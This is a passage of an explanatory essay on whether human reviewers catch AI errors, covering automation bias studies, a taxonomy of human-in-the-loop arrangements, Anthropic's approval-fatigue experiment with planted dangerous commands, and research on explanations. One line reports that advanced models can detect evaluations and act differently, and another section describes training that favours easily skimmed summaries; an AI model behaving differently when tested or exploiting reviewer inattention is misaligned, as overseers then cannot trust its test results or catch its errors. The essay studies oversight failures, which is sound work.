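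*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also matches the action to the kind of doubt, proposing human review where people may legitimately disagree with the usual answer and domain experts where the model and people both struggle. The benefits office, by contrast, puts all these cases in one queue.

### What the person can learn from each arrangement

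Chiodo and colleagues describe how much a person contributes using computability theory, the study of which problems a program can solve. They start from an "oracle machine", a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with whatever answer it receives. In their account, the person is the oracle. The theory includes no assumption about how she reaches her answer or whether it is right.

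A person contributes to a program's computation only by answering a "real query", a question whose answer can change the set of possible outputs. In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries, and the person can only let the program finish or stop it. In *endpoint action* there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output. In *involved interaction* there is more than one, with no limit fixed in advance, and the program continues computing between answers.

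The table compares the three, using the route planner that Chiodo and colleagues give as their example and a version for the benefits office.

| Arrangement | Route planner | Benefits office | What the person can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | The driver accepts the only route on offer or ignores it | The caseworker releases the refusal or stops it | The output |
| Endpoint action | The driver picks one of several labelled routes | The caseworker presses "Confirm" or "Reverse" | The output and the alternatives on the screen |
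| Involved interaction | The program requests travel times, luggage and companions in turn, and may end by suggesting the train | The program requests facts one at a time and recalculates after each answer | Some of the facts that affect the result, and when they come in |

Endpoint action corresponds to what mathematicians call a many-one reduction, where a program asks an oracle (here, the human) one question and returns the answer unchanged. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, where the program may ask repeatedly and process the answers. Turing reductions include all many-one reductions and others besides, so repeated interaction with the same person can solve more problems. Chiodo and colleagues therefore favour involved interaction. They also argue that it makes the software less opaque, because each question has to be in a form that a person understands, which splits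 one large black box into several smaller ones with readable questions and answers between them.

This classification helps identify review steps where the person's answer can't affect anything. But it depends only on the program. It treats the person as a fixed oracle and leaves out what happens inside the oracle, which determines whether review improves accuracy. Suppose one caseworker has four minutes and a summary, while another has an hour, the full file and the rheumatologist's phone number. If both press "Confirm" or "Reverse" at the end, both arrangements are classified as endpoint action.

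More questions don't guarantee more evidence either. The program could ask the caseworker twenty questions about joint pain, each of which might change the result, without ever asking about the illegible page. Asking whether the file contains a specialist's letter would be more useful than all twenty.

Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the formalism also leaves out human limits. A program with a fixed set of 20 yes-or-no questions could in theory present every combination of answers as one choice at the end. A person can answer 20 questions but can't choose from a list of 1,048,576 options. It is also hard to prove which arrangement an office has, because a designer could collect the caseworker's answers and write software that doesn't use them. Chiodo and colleagues therefore pair the formalism with a list of practical failures, including too little time, incomplete outputs and fatigue.

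They also note that the longer the exchange between a person and the system, the harder it becomes to tell whether a human answer or a machine step caused an error. A single click at the end is much easier to trace to a person, even though that person may have learned the least.

### Doctors also trust instruments they can't explain

A doctor acts on blood tests whose chemistry she couldn't reproduce, and a manager approves a building on an engineer's word. Most people consider this sensible, so it may seem unfair to expect a caseworker to understand her software. Müller notes that people hardly ever know all the relevant facts when they act, and cites an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that critics hold AI to a double standard.

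The objection is right that a caseworker doesn't need to follow the calculation behind a score if she has other good grounds for relying on it. The doctor has such grounds when somebody has measured how often the blood test is wrong, the laboratory uses it under conditions where those measurements hold, and people independent of the manufacturer have checked the results.

AI systems can come reasonably close to this. Rost describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that use AI. It had authorised over 1,250 of them by early 2025. Manufacturers must show that a device is safe and effective, with evidence that any qualified person can review. Most of the devices use fixed algorithms, so hospitals run the same software that the FDA assessed. A database collects reports of harm after approval, and the agency can order recalls.

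COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model, but there is much less reason to rely on it. Rost cites research in which it predicted reoffending only slightly better than untrained volunteers, and finds no systematic way to report or investigate errors in algorithmic sentencing. Rost was the only person to rate these arrangements and offers the wider patterns as hypotheses, but the contrast suggests that outside checks matter more than whether an expert could understand the software.

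An error rate is also reliable only under conditions similar to those of the test. A new claim form, a different scanner or a software update could make last year's figure useless to the benefits office. Independent testing matters too, since the VA's internal check had passed the summary sheets that outside inspectors found deficient. Some of the most advanced general-purpose models can also detect an evaluation and behave differently during it, as Rost notes, so their test error rates may not apply in ordinary use.

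Suppose the benefits software passes on all counts and its scores are well calibrated. It is then known to be wrong on 38% of claims like this one. A doctor who received a result that unreliable would repeat the test or order a different one. The comparison with instruments therefore supports letting the software decide the claims it scores at 99%, but not having a caseworker confirm its answers on the claims it escalates. And if the software is reliable enough to follow without question, the office doesn't need a caseworker to confirm its answers.

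A manager can question a human expert but not an instrument. In a column for the Hong Kong newspaper *The Standard*, Ng and Ng point out that an AI's account of its own work "is another generated output", which may not describe how it reached the result, and that the AI bears no consequences if it is wrong. An engineer's explanation can also be a rationalisation, but the engineer can go back to the site and measure again, and has a professional reputation to lose.

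Trusting an instrument doesn't justify trusting whatever somebody puts into it. A doctor who can't explain a blood test can still check that the sample came from the right patient. Similarly, the caseworker in the benefits office could check that the software had the whole file, without knowing anything about the model, if her screen listed the pages from which the software extracted no text.

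## Why do reviewers let wrong outputs through?

Showing the caseworker which page the software couldn't read would help only if she then acted on what the page contained. People often follow a machine's output, or assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, even when the available evidence shows otherwise. Researchers call this automation bias.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A reviewer makes an error of commission when she acts on a wrong output, for example by confirming a refusal despite having the rheumatologist's letter open in front of her. She makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the machine gave no warning. If the benefits software normally flags missing documents, she might overlook an obvious gap in the page numbers because no flag appeared.

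*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that wasn't on fire. Three quarters of them did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

In one experiment, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice from the software increased errors of commission by 65.8% and errors of omission by 33.3%, compared with no advice. This was partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

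### Evidence ignored and evidence overruled

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias by what the person does with contrary evidence. In the weak form, she doesn't consult it even though it is easily available, as when a caseworker never opens the letter. In the strong form, she considers it and follows the machine anyway, as when a colleague reads the letter, thinks the claimant probably qualifies and still presses "Confirm" because the software is usually right. A reminder to open the file might help the caseworker, but not the colleague, who has already read the letter.

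Both forms of automation bias require evidence that a competent person could have found with reasonable effort, and Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. So the caseworker with four minutes to review a 140-page file doesn't show automation bias when she misses the letter. A manager who called her biased would be blaming her judgement for an error caused by the office's staffing decision.

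The strong form is harder to demonstrate. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates shown. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the experts abandoned their own assessment for a contradictory one from the AI in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates. Switching improved the answer in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates.

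Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38 as strong automation bias. They consider the objection that an expert who is unsure of her own estimate may be sensible to defer, but reply that well-placed trust depends on the system's reliability, not the expert's confidence. That seems right, but it also means that a single bad outcome doesn't prove bias. Someone who is right 70% of the time and always defers to a system that is right 80% of the time will sometimes give up a correct answer but will be right more often overall. In the pathology study, switching worsened only nine more estimates than it improved, and the experts' overall performance rose with the AI.

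Jovchevski and colleagues describe a trust game that provides clearer evidence. Participants looked at another player's record and judged whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought the other player was very likely to refuse, 6% chose to cooperate when they had no advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to cooperate. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

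### Anchoring

One way that a machine's output influences a reviewer is by giving her a number to start from. In anchoring, the first figure a person sees pulls her own estimate towards it. Researchers often measure this with the weight of advice. If *I* is her initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* her final estimate, the weight is:

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, they have given the AI's advice a weight of one half. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's first estimate, and that its influence grew under time pressure. Time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct answers more often, but when they did abandon one, their final answer was further from the truth.

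Rosbach and colleagues note that it would generally be rational to give well-intentioned, independent advice a weight near one half, and that people typically give advice a weight of only about 30%. A weight near one half becomes a problem when the AI is much less accurate than the expert, or when it makes an error the expert could have seen.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026) tested whether a wrong figure is harder to correct when it comes from an AI. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise, with each of its five answers already marked correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had suggested the grade, and others that an AI had. In one version, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. In the other, only one was correct, so the fair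 grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient.

When the suggestion was too harsh and came from a colleague, the teachers' grades were on average about 1.4 points away from the fair one. The AI label increased that distance by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between the teachers (0.20 points without adjustment). When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

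The AI label therefore accounts for only a small part of the error. Teachers gave grades far from the fair one even when they believed a colleague had suggested the 5, although they could work out the right answer by counting. Every teacher saw a suggested grade, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have graded without one.

Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to teachers' belief in the AI's ability. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because teachers rated the AI's ability only after they had chosen a grade. They also rated it below a human colleague's in both versions, which makes it hard to believe that they deferred to the AI because they thought it was the better grader. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology. The differences between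 these groups and the others were uncertain, but they give no reason to expect people who are confident with technology to be better reviewers.

### Saved effort

Checking takes work, and a reviewer can avoid the work by accepting the machine's answer. On one of the two accounts that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, this is the root of automation bias. People economise on mental effort, so they use the output as a substitute for looking at the evidence. (The other account puts it down to excessive trust.)

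The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. A benefits office could create the same problem by letting caseworkers confirm a refusal with one click but making them fill in a form to reverse it.

Saving effort is often sensible. If the software is right on 99% of one type of claim, a caseworker who spends an hour checking each one will work about 100 hours for every error. But she may get into the habit of accepting the software's answer on those claims without checking, then do the same with claims scored at 62%. Saving effort can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Greek teachers only had to count correct answers.

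### Learned trust

People also check less when a machine has usually been right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Better software can therefore lower the share of errors that reviewers catch, but the results can still improve. If the software is right on 90 of 100 claims and the caseworker catches half of the errors, five remain. If the software improves to 98 and she catches only one error in ten, fewer than two remain.

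Some of this trust exists before a person has used the system. In one study that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one before they had used either. A warning may help a little. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who knew the AI could make mistakes said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. People who accepted more of the AI's wrong advice also found it more helpful, but this correlation doesn't show which came first.

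People ought to lose misplaced trust in an AI when they see the results of their decisions. Most experiments on people and AI don't show participants those results, but *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) did so in two experiments, with 105 and 118 doctors recruited online. Each doctor saw 60 fictional patients with a fictional disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the drug actually worked no better for one group than for the other. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

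In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so its real effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so its real effectiveness was zero.

| | Real effectiveness | Doctors' rating for "high sensitivity" patients | Doctors' rating for "low sensitivity" patients | Share of "high" patients treated | Share of "low" patients treated |
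|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 50 | 69.5 | 51 | 89% | 56% |
| Second experiment | 0 | 67.6 | 47.2 | 78% | 37% |

The false label raised ratings by about 20 points in both experiments. But doctors in the second also rated the useless drug 47 for patients the AI had labelled as unlikely to benefit. The label doesn't explain that part of the mistake, which probably has more to do with how often patients recovered anyway.

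Following the labels also reduced what the doctors could learn. In the second experiment, the average doctor left only six or seven of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, so she had few chances to see that untreated patients recovered just as often. A caseworker who confirms nearly every refusal has a similar problem, because she rarely sees what happens when she reverses one.

The doctors may have been reasonable to defer to the label, because doctors learn to follow tested classification systems and these doctors knew nothing else about the disease. Vinas and colleagues discuss this possibility but argue that the doctors' ratings should still have followed the recoveries they saw. The study had no comparison group with labels from a human, and an earlier version with internet volunteers, which didn't explicitly say the labels came from an AI, produced the same pattern. So people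 may defer to official-looking categories in general, whether or not an AI assigns them. In the first experiment, doctors who considered the AI more reliable didn't follow its labels any more closely, which counts against the view that conscious trust drives the effect.

### An AI for heart sounds that got worse

Trust that was reasonable at first can become dangerous if a system deteriorates. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues simulated such a deterioration in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). With advice from an AI, 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. They were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its advice so that it was right on 90% of the sounds in the first block,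 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

In the first block, the physicians were right 81.45% of the time, which was worse than the AI. In the second and third, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians who judged the same sounds before seeing its advice. In the fourth, the AI was wrong every time, and the physicians caught 58.33% of its errors, compared with the 50% they would have caught by tossing a coin.

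Few of the 48 participants realised that the AI had become less reliable. After the experiment, six (12.5%) mentioned it without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, while its accuracy fell from 90% to zero.

Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a set of techniques that make people think before they accept advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that earlier research found that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance, so there was good reason to expect it to work. Answering first also removes the usual opportunity for anchoring, because the physician forms a view before seeing the AI's figure.

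Having physicians answer before they saw the AI's advice didn't help in this experiment. In the last of the four blocks, physicians who answered first had a final accuracy of 52.08%, compared with 64.58% for those who saw the advice first. Over all four blocks, the two groups didn't differ detectably, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is harmful in general.

The physicians who answered first must have given up correct answers. There were only two options and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so whenever it disagreed with a physician, the physician was right. The physicians' unaided accuracy had not fallen significantly across the blocks, but their confidence in their unaided answers had, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question their own hearing when the AI disagreed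 with them. If so, the physicians were showing strong automation bias, and requiring people to form their own opinion can't prevent them from abandoning that opinion.

The radiologists in the knee-scan study had also committed to a diagnosis first, yet they rarely gave up a correct one. Confidence may be one reason for the difference. The physicians in the heart-sound study rated their own listening skills 3 out of 5 on average, and nearly half reported no professional experience.

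The collapse was faster and more complete than most real failures would be, and the blocks always came in the same order. A doctor on a ward would have other clues, such as the patient's general condition, but also more distractions.

### Rare errors

Most systems that an organisation keeps using are wrong much less often than that AI was, and rare errors are hard to catch for a different reason. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports an image-labelling experiment in which people missed over half of the targets when 10% of the images contained one. When 90% did, they raised false alarms on over half of the images without a target.

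Combining several people's answers usually reduced both kinds of mistake, but it did not reduce misses at 10% or false alarms at 90%. Adding a second caseworker to look for rare errors may therefore help little, because both caseworkers will tend to miss them.

Leaning toward the software's answer is sometimes right. Suppose an odd inconsistency appears in the summary for 80% of the software's wrong outputs and 5% of its right ones. If the software is right on 700 of 1,000 claims, the inconsistency appears on 240 wrong outputs and 35 right ones, so a caseworker who wants as many correct decisions as possible should reverse all of them. If the software is right on 990 of 1,000 claims, the inconsistency appears on eight wrong outputs and about 50 right ones. Reversing all of those would overturn about six right decisions for every error corrected, so she should ignore the inconsistency.

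She would then miss all the errors. But she faces this choice only because her screen offers just two buttons. If she could set aside the 58 or so claims with the inconsistency and read their files, she wouldn't have to either ignore the inconsistency or reverse all of those claims.

### Repetition and approval fatigue

AI coding agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and many ask for permission before each action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people approve so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to them.

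To measure how well people catch dangerous commands in such prompts, the AI company Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work with its coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured.

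The reviewers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Their catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated check that blocks commands it classifies as risky stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its catch rate did not change with session length.

Adding the testers' review to the automated check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers stopped just six commands that the check had allowed.

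These figures warrant caution, partly because Anthropic sells the product and published them to support its decision to make the automated check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Anthropic gives no comparable figures for the share of safe commands that the testers and the automated check each blocked. This is a serious gap because a check that blocked every command would catch all the bad ones but be useless.

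The decline during sessions is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures of 17% and 5% come from different people who saw it at different points. Testers who got through many prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. But the rate was only 17% even early in a session, so fatigue from the session can't explain most of the misses.

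Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. That figure alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably safe and a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. A more informative figure is that users of the same product reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. People evidently do push back when they see a whole plan, although some will reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found an error.

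Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm, and the two sets of sessions may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment. Despite its results, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

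A user may keep approving an agent's actions without trusting it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that scrutiny depended on time pressure and the importance of the task as well as on trust. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. For example, an agent that stops asking about a type of command after 20 approvals might be relying on a user who stopped reading the requests at the fifth.

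A person who approves an agent's actions automatically can still supervise it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users let the agent take more actions without asking for approval but also interrupt it more often. They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong, which could be a better use of their attention than reading every approval prompt.

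### Loss of skill

Mitchell and colleagues think the damage outlasts the session. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", extending Bainbridge's argument about plant operators' fading skills to people who supervise AI agents. They add that a beginner may never acquire the skills.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of the results. If a tired user approves a plan without reading it, that approval counts as a success. Training could then favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would lead the next user to review even more superficially.

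Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that these effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas the user of an agent has to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These arguments show that reviewing an agent is harder than using a search engine, but not that people can't get better at it.

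The paper argues a position and reports no experiment of its own. Its evidence includes programmers' accounts of their own boredom and an early study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but neither measures how many errors a reviewer catches. A better test would follow the same reviewers for months and plant errors at intervals in the outputs they review. Loss of skill is a plausible cause of missed errors, and Schlicker and colleagues also raise it as a risk for doctors, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for anchoring or inattention.

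### Rejecting correct advice

Reviewers also reject correct outputs, which can do just as much harm. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger plane. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and acted on their own wrong judgement.

Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject good advice from a machine, and "disuse" for when people stop using a reliable system. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided or overrode it even though it clearly outperformed human judgement. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are another common cause. If the benefits software flagged missing documents in 50 complete files, the caseworker might well ignore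 the flag on the 51st, even if it was right.

Wrongful overrides, in which a reviewer rejects correct advice, are easy to overlook in experiments that present only wrong advice. They appear when researchers count both the wrong advice people accept and the correct advice they reject, as in the knee-scan study.

In the heart-sound study, the same physicians followed a good AI too seldom in the first block and a useless one too often in the last. In the first block, the AI was right on nine sounds out of ten, but the physicians were right on only 81.45%. They must have gone against between 9.5% of its correct answers, if they always missed its one error, and about 21%, if they always caught it.

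This suggests that reviewers adjust their reliance on a machine too little for how good it is, rather than simply being too trusting or too suspicious by nature. A reviewer who defers to every system to roughly the same extent will look too suspicious when the system is excellent and too trusting when it is poor.

A long run of correct outputs seems to make a reviewer more likely to let errors through, while noticing mistakes, especially false alarms, seems to make her more likely to reject good advice. She also seems to favor whichever answer takes less work. Her confidence in herself relative to the machine may matter more than either its track record or the effort involved. In the pathology study, experts with more experience and more confidence in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI. In the heart-sound study, physicians lost confidence in their own answers before they lost trust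 in the AI's.

Experience doesn't protect people consistently. Jovchevski and colleagues cite one study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow wrong advice, and another in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Experience could plausibly have both effects, because it makes people better at spotting errors but also gives them more years of seeing the machine be right.

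Telling reviewers to be more sceptical is therefore a crude remedy. A caseworker who becomes more sceptical without getting better at recognising errors will reverse more right outputs as well as more wrong ones, which is a bad trade if the software is usually right. It would be better for reviewers to accept fewer wrong outputs and also reverse fewer right ones, and there is some evidence that this is possible. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy a target identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched its reliability more closely than the public's did. Cadets are trained in both AI and high-stakes decisions, which might explain the result, but they also differ from the public in other ways, so the comparison can't show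 that the training was responsible.

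## Do explanations help reviewers find errors?

Designers often add explanations to an AI system hoping that reviewers will accept fewer wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones. If the caseworker could see why the software scored a claim "ineligible", she might notice when the reasons were bad. Whether she does depends on the explanation, and people use "a good explanation" to mean three different things.

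An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces its reader. It is *faithful* if it correctly reports what produced the output. It is *verifiable* if the reviewer can use it to check whether the output is right with less effort than redoing the work would take.

An explanation can be plausible, faithful or verifiable without being all three. If the software refuses a claim because of the claimant's postcode but displays the reason "no specialist care", that reason is plausible but unfaithful. If the software displayed every number in its calculation, the explanation would be faithful, but the caseworker couldn't use it to check the refusal. A reference to a page in the file can be verifiable even if the software looked for the page only after reaching its answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) compares this to the way people often solve a problem by intuition and work out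 the justification afterwards. The justification doesn't describe how they found the answer, but somebody else can still check it.

### Four common kinds of explanation

Feature weights list how much each item in the file raised or lowered the score. Similar cases are past claims that resemble the current one. A counterfactual describes a change to the file that would have changed the result. Written reasons are prose written by a language model.

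| Kind | Example | Plausible | Faithful | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | "No specialist care: −0.21. Age 58: +0.04." | Usually | Exactly for a simple model, roughly for a complex one | Rarely, because the reviewer can check the facts but not the weights |
| Similar cases | Three earlier joint-pain claims, all refusals | If the cases look alike | Only if the software really decides by comparing cases | Partly, if she can see differences that matter |
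| Counterfactual | "A specialist's report of difficulty standing would have changed this result." | Usually | Yes, if the software really gives that result after the change | Partly, because she can check whether the condition is true |
| Written reasons | A paragraph on why the claim fails | Almost always | Not guaranteed | Only if the text leads her to evidence |

A simple model that adds up points calculates its output directly from the weights. For a complex model, a separate program such as LIME alters the input many times, records how the output changes, and estimates weights from the results. Fok and Weld note that such estimates are approximations by definition.

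Suppose the caseworker gets one of three explanations along with the 62% score. One is a fluent paragraph saying that the claimant has moderate joint pain, has seen no specialist, and has not shown a serious limit on standing. The caseworker could notice if the paragraph contradicted itself or applied the wrong rule. But she couldn't tell whether the software had misread a fact, because a paragraph based on a false fact can read just as well.

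A list of weighted factors could show the reviewer that the system counted something it shouldn't, such as the claimant's postcode. It could also reveal an error in a fact she happens to know, such as the claimant's age. It wouldn't help her judge whether −0.21 is the right weight for a lack of specialist care, because she has no correct figure to compare it with.

The third explanation cites the page that decides the matter: "Page 31, family doctor's note: pain moderate, walks unaided." She can open page 31 in a few seconds and see whether the software misread the note, or whether the note is ten years old or belongs to another patient.

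None of the three would reveal the rheumatologist's letter, because the software produces all of them from the same incomplete text. The paragraph and the list would make things worse by presenting "no specialist care" as a finding.

A page reference is also less useful for checking a refusal than for checking an award, because a refusal often rests on something being absent. One page can prove that a specialist saw the claimant, but no single page can prove that none did. Fok and Weld describe the same asymmetry in mazes, where a highlighted path proves that there is a way out, but a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is none.

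A counterfactual explanation would come closest to helping. A statement such as "A specialist's report of difficulty standing would have changed this result" gives the caseworker something to look for in the file and a question to ask the claimant, although it doesn't show that such a report exists.

### Better when the AI is right, worse when it is wrong

In early experiments, people who saw an AI's answers with explanations did better than people working alone, which seemed to show that explanations helped. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one test on fake reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI 74.6%. Anything that made people follow that AI more often would have raised their accuracy, whether or not it helped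 them think.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 online participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and most also saw an explanation. This was usually a set of highlighted words for the reviews, and for the logic questions it was a short argument that a research team member had adapted from a test-preparation book.

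On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the answer were right 88% of the time. That difference was not detectable, and explanations made no detectable difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

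The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong on them, people with an explanation did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes here were ones most people could spot themselves, so participants may have learned to rely on it less.

Participants liked explanations more than the results justified. On the logic questions, one group saw only the AI's confidence, while another saw explanations that also argued for the second-best answer when the AI was unsure. The AI's help was rated useful by 63% of the group with explanations and 45% of the group without them, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A person wrote these explanations, so poor machine-written text can't be why accuracy was similar.

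The AI in these experiments is now very old, but newer experiments have found the same pattern. *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions, with a financial reward for accuracy. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. In the terms used for the caseworker, explanations lowered both the wrongful override rate and the catch rate by over four points.

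Explanations can still raise overall accuracy. If the two effects stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, explanations would lead to more correct decisions whenever the AI was right more than about 52% of the time. The gain would be about 0.9 percentage points if the AI was right 62% of the time, and about 3.4 points if it was right 90% of the time. But these gains would come from students following the AI more often, and a student who always followed it would only match its accuracy. If an office adds a reviewer to catch the AI's errors, explanations would lead her to catch fewer of them.

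Written reasons have a similar effect on experienced people. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation than those who worked alone, especially when it recommended rejection. Written reasons increased agreement further but did not improve the quality of decisions compared with the recommendation alone.

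The 19% covers both groups with AI, so it doesn't measure what the written reasons added. Reports also differ on whether evaluators given written reasons did better than those with no AI. Lane and colleagues reported in 2025 that both groups with AI did better. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), which cites a later version of the work, reports that only the recommendation without reasons improved on human judgement. Either way, the reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the AI without making them more accurate.

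Lane and colleagues found that evaluators followed the AI more when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across criteria. They suggest that evaluators used a coherent story as a shortcut for judging the recommendation. They also found some evidence that written reasons led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential. Organisations have difficulty noticing this kind of mistake because nobody builds the rejected ideas to find out whether they would have worked.

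*Innovating with Generative AI* suggests leaving out the AI's reasons when people screen ideas, or having the AI make the strongest case for each idea before anyone scores it. Similarly, a benefits office could have its software list the best evidence for eligibility next to every proposed refusal. However, arguing for more than one answer has had modest results so far. In Bansal and colleagues' main experiments, people who saw such arguments were no more accurate overall than people who saw only the AI's confidence.

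In a broader review of 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) similarly concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. For example, when 92 radiologists read mammograms, heatmaps that coloured the areas influencing the AI improved their accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the heatmaps tended to lead to over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists focused on the coloured areas and neglected the rest of the image.

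Changing the format or length of explanations did not solve the problem. In a study of 41 people who screened chemotherapy prescriptions, none of the four explanation formats significantly improved how well they detected wrong recommendations. Among 220 psychiatrists who chose antidepressants, very simple explanations were the most misleading when the AI was wrong. But in personnel selection, complex explanations increased people's mental workload and made the information harder to process.

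The total of 19,774 participants makes the evidence on explanations look stronger than it is. One experiment on identifying aeroplanes supplied 9,000 of them, and it examined how people's trust depended on their knowledge of AI. Romeo and Conti also left out conference papers, which excluded Bansal and colleagues' experiments. They selected studies about automation bias, so experiments in which explanations worked well may have been less likely to qualify.

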